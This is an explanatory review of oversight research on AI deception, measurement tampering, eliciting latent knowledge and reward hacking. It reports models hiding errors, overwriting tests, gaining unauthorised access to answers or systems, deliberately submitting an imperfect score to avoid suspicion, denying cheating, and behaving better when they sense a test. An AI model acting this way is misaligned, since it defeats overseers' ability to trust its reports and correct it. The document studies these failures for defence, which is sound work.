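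### Correcting for what the rater missed

If developers knew what raters believed, they could try to infer from the ratings what the raters want. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes works, but that the ratings can be compatible with several different sets of values. For example, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant's error-hiding was switched on. The ratings depend only on an average of the values of these two outcomes, so they are compatible with the user greatly preferring successes in which error-hiding was on. In four test settings, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that took account of the rater's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck.

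*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simple change for cases in which the rater understands everything she sees but doesn't see everything. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model is trained to predict ratings from the full record of what the assistant did, so it can learn that hidden errors get good ratings. Under the proposal, it is trained to predict them only from what the rater saw. It could then learn from the logs that errors are bad, and apply this later to full records that include the hidden errors. This depends on the reward model treating errors in full records the same way as errors in logs.

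A more elaborate approach, from *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses a second model to look for deception. This monitor reads everything the agent did and writes a criticism, which a fixed verifier checks against the record. The monitor is rewarded for exposing real deception and penalized for false accusations and missed deception, while the agent is penalized for each deception the verifier confirms. In the CUDA example, hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 more than normal logging and leads to a cover-up half the time, so any penalty above 1 for each exposed cover-up would make normal logging the better choice.

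Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and large enough penalties, the agent does not deceive in equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the monitor could do better by changing its strategy. With a suitable penalty, the result still holds if the verifier's errors are smaller than half the monitor's reward for a correct exposure. In experiments with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, their method outperformed the best alternative by 26.0 percent at reducing deception in role-playing tasks, and by 39.8 percent at completing a shopping task without deception. The gains persisted when the monitor was much less capable than the agent. But the verifier can confirm only what the record supports, so the method helps most when the evidence exists and the rater just didn't have time to read it.

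### The diamond in the vault

Sometimes nobody could recognise the tampering even with the full record. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. The AI's predictor takes a plan and predicts what the cameras will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for a plan whose video they would rate highly. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

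To predict that video correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the theft and the picture somewhere in its calculations. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train a model to report such facts. The obvious approach is to add a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in hard ones.

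Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" translates the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator would look up where the diamond is and report that it is in a thief's bag. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer.

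| Case | In the training data? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| Someone clumsily tapes a picture over the camera | Yes | No | No |
| Someone fakes the video so well that no person could tell | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters give the same answers on the training data, so training on it doesn't favour either. Adding more examples of the same kind doesn't help. Neither does adding hard cases, because people would label the perfect fake "yes". Labelling mistakes favour the simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 examples in a predictable way, the simulator's answers match all 10 of those labels and the translator's match none.

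Which reporter the training produces matters because the AI may use the reporter's answers to choose its plans. The AI would search for plans that keep the diamond safe if the reporter were a direct translator, but for plans that make people think it is safe if the reporter were a human simulator. This is a practical form of the pointers problem.

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the translator, because the predictor already has to understand what is going on. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, and they describe ways in which richer training data and methods of favouring honest answers could still fail. These failures would occur in just the cases that people can't check, so even anyone who finds this standard too strict, and wants only a method that usually works, would find it hard to know how often a method worked.

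Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach, which is to examine why the predictor predicts that the cameras will show a diamond. Normally it makes this prediction because the diamond will be there. If it makes the same prediction for a different internal reason, someone may be about to tamper with the cameras.

### Testing detectors of false measurements

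Redwood Research's *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets in which several measurements can all wrongly indicate success. In one of them, based on the vault, each example is a short computer program. A list representing the vault starts with a diamond in it, a "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and the program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one example, the diamond is gone, but the vault contains an equally hard rock, and the protector's code has overwritten the other two measurements.

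The detector gets 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones without true labels. In 40 percent of the untrusted examples, all the measurements are positive and the diamond is there, while in another 10 percent they are all positive but the diamond is missing. The test measures how often the detector gives an example of the first kind a higher score than one of the second. Random guessing would succeed half the time.

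Ordinary training may produce a detector that only predicts whether all three measurements will be positive. On the trusted examples, this gives the same answers as predicting whether there is a diamond, just as a human simulator and a direct translator agree on easy cases.

Another dataset consists of stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI that has to make a certain profit. In some of them, the AI plans to fool the auditor with a fake bank website and false transaction records. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what the auditor would find by looking at the bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions.

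Roger and colleagues found methods that beat simple ones on most of the datasets but fell short of the maximum possible score. The examples are useful because researchers know the truth about each one. But Roger and colleagues wrote or prompted the tampering themselves, and an AI that learned to tamper during training might do it in ways that are harder to detect.

### Knowledge that models do not report

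Later experiments tested whether language models report what they know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to uncover the secret was to write the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. This shows that people can sometimes extract knowledge that a model falsely denies having. The task was easier than the vault problem, though, because people could recognise the right answer when they saw it.

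In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers altered models' answers while the models were still writing them. All 19 models registered the change internally, assigning lower probabilities to the words that followed it, but almost none reported any tampering. When a model mentioned something odd, it blamed a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. This surprise is a weak kind of knowledge, since a model can find a word unlikely without representing how it got there. But the models had no obvious motive to hide the tampering, so the result is a good reason not to treat every false explanation from a model as a lie.

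Researchers can also look inside a model without asking it anything. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. They trained another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Both copies received a higher reward when the reconstruction was more accurate. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this.

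The method avoids one cause of the human-simulator problem because the training rewards descriptions that help reconstruct the numbers, rather than ones people agree with. But it doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so a phrase could help the second copy reconstruct the numbers while meaning something different to a human reader.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from trying to explain neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic runs monitors built on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason for the shift is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for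 instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

A model's unspoken belief that it is being tested can make the test misleading. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 percent of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. When researchers suppressed the part of its internal activity that represented being in a test, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The suppression may have affected the model in other ways, but the increase is still strong evidence that the original tests understated its misbehavior.

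### Passing the check without doing the task

In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured how often models exploit flaws in a check. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass, so any model that passes must have cheated. Frontier models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tasks that required tools and measured how often they used exploits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0 percent, and completed 86.2 and 88.5 percent of the tasks, so these models could do well without cheating. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, 13.9 percent. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, DeepSeek-R1-Zero is DeepSeek-V3 with added reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-V3's rate was 0.6 percent. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning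 increased the cheating, but it covers only one family of models.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) found much higher rates when it planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Seven frontier agents took a shortcut in 57.1 percent of runs and often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Prompts that drew attention to validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them would not admit it afterwards.

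In the newest comparison, the AI safety company Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. This counts against the idea that more capable models must cheat more, but some of these seven may have behaved well because they recognised the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

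Averaging these rates would be a mistake. *EvalSafetyGap* warns that they depend on the task, the software around the model and whether the model could inspect the tests. The evaluations also count different things as cheating. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using. This was harmful, but it did free up the space. An agent that overwrites a test so that it always passes has changed only the signal used to judge its work.

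Outside such tests, AI agents have sometimes interfered with the systems that monitor them.

### What a cheating model wants

A model that passes a check without doing the task may have a preference for the signal the check produces. Or it may have misunderstood the task, for instance by taking "make the tests pass" literally. Training may also have given it a habit of editing tests regardless of the result. These explanations correspond to different preferences, and the habit may involve no preference about the signal or the world.

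Some evidence counts against misunderstanding as the main cause of the shortcuts in *BAITBENCH*. Clearer instructions made less difference than they should have if the agents had mainly been confused, and the agents recognised their own results as invalid. The shortcuts could still come from a preference for the signal or from a trained habit. A false denial afterwards doesn't settle which, because a model may have learned to describe its work as successful.

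An Anthropic document that Højmark and colleagues cite describes a more revealing case. A Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A fixed habit of getting the highest possible score would not produce this behaviour. The model adjusted its answer to how an overseer would see it, though it may have wanted to avoid detection for the sake of the score or for some other reason.

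Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to the company's own security failures, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model that is too determined to finish its task differs from one that wants only the signal that it has finished, though both may break the same rule.

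An experiment could separate the three explanations by changing what the model believes about the user and the score. Suppose a model often edits the tests when a user asks it to make them pass. Researchers could compare its behaviour in three versions of the task:

| Explanation | Original task | The user clearly wants a working program, but only the tests affect the score | The request is unchanged, but a fault gives every attempt the same score |
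|---|---|---|---|
| It wants a high score | Edits the tests | Edits the tests | Has no reason to edit |
| It misunderstood the task | Edits the tests | Stops editing | Edits the tests |
| It has a habit of editing tests | Edits the tests | Edits the tests | Edits the tests |

Real models may show a mixture. If a model edited the tests in 60 percent of runs of the original task, 50 percent when the user's wishes were clear and 15 percent when the score was fixed, most of the editing would depend on the score. With 300 runs of each version, random variation would typically shift each rate by only 2 or 3 percentage points. The researchers could also offer a way to raise the score that was unlike anything in the model's training. A model that wanted a high score would have a reason to use it, while a habit of editing tests would not lead the model to it.

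Describing the new scoring in the prompt would be risky. When Højmark and colleagues examined such prompts, some models recognised a test and gave the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. GPT-5.5, for example, noticed the conflict between a user and a grader and sided with the user because it thought the evaluators wanted that. Training the model on invented documents, as in their study of o3, would make the test less obvious. The documents should attribute the fixed score to a technical fault, because the model might otherwise take a change in the grading as evidence of what users want. In an early version of their method, models that learned what one party preferred often assumed that other parties preferred it too.

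The researchers should first try the experiment on models they have trained to have each of the three motives. If it could not identify the motives of these models, its results for other models would mean little.

The o3 study changed the model's beliefs about the score in a similar way, and found that these beliefs affected its behaviour more as training went on. The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the study with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a small course project, but it is a reason not to assume that all models trained on automatic checks develop the same preferences. Even a positive result would not settle the dispute over whether trained agents seek reward for its own sake.

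If a model stopped editing the tests once it understood the user, it might want the program to work, or it might only want the user to be satisfied with the program. To tell these preferences apart, researchers could add a fault that the tests miss and the user will never notice, and let the model discover it. Fixing the fault would take extra work without improving the score or the user's opinion, so a model that cared only about satisfying the user would have no reason to fix it.
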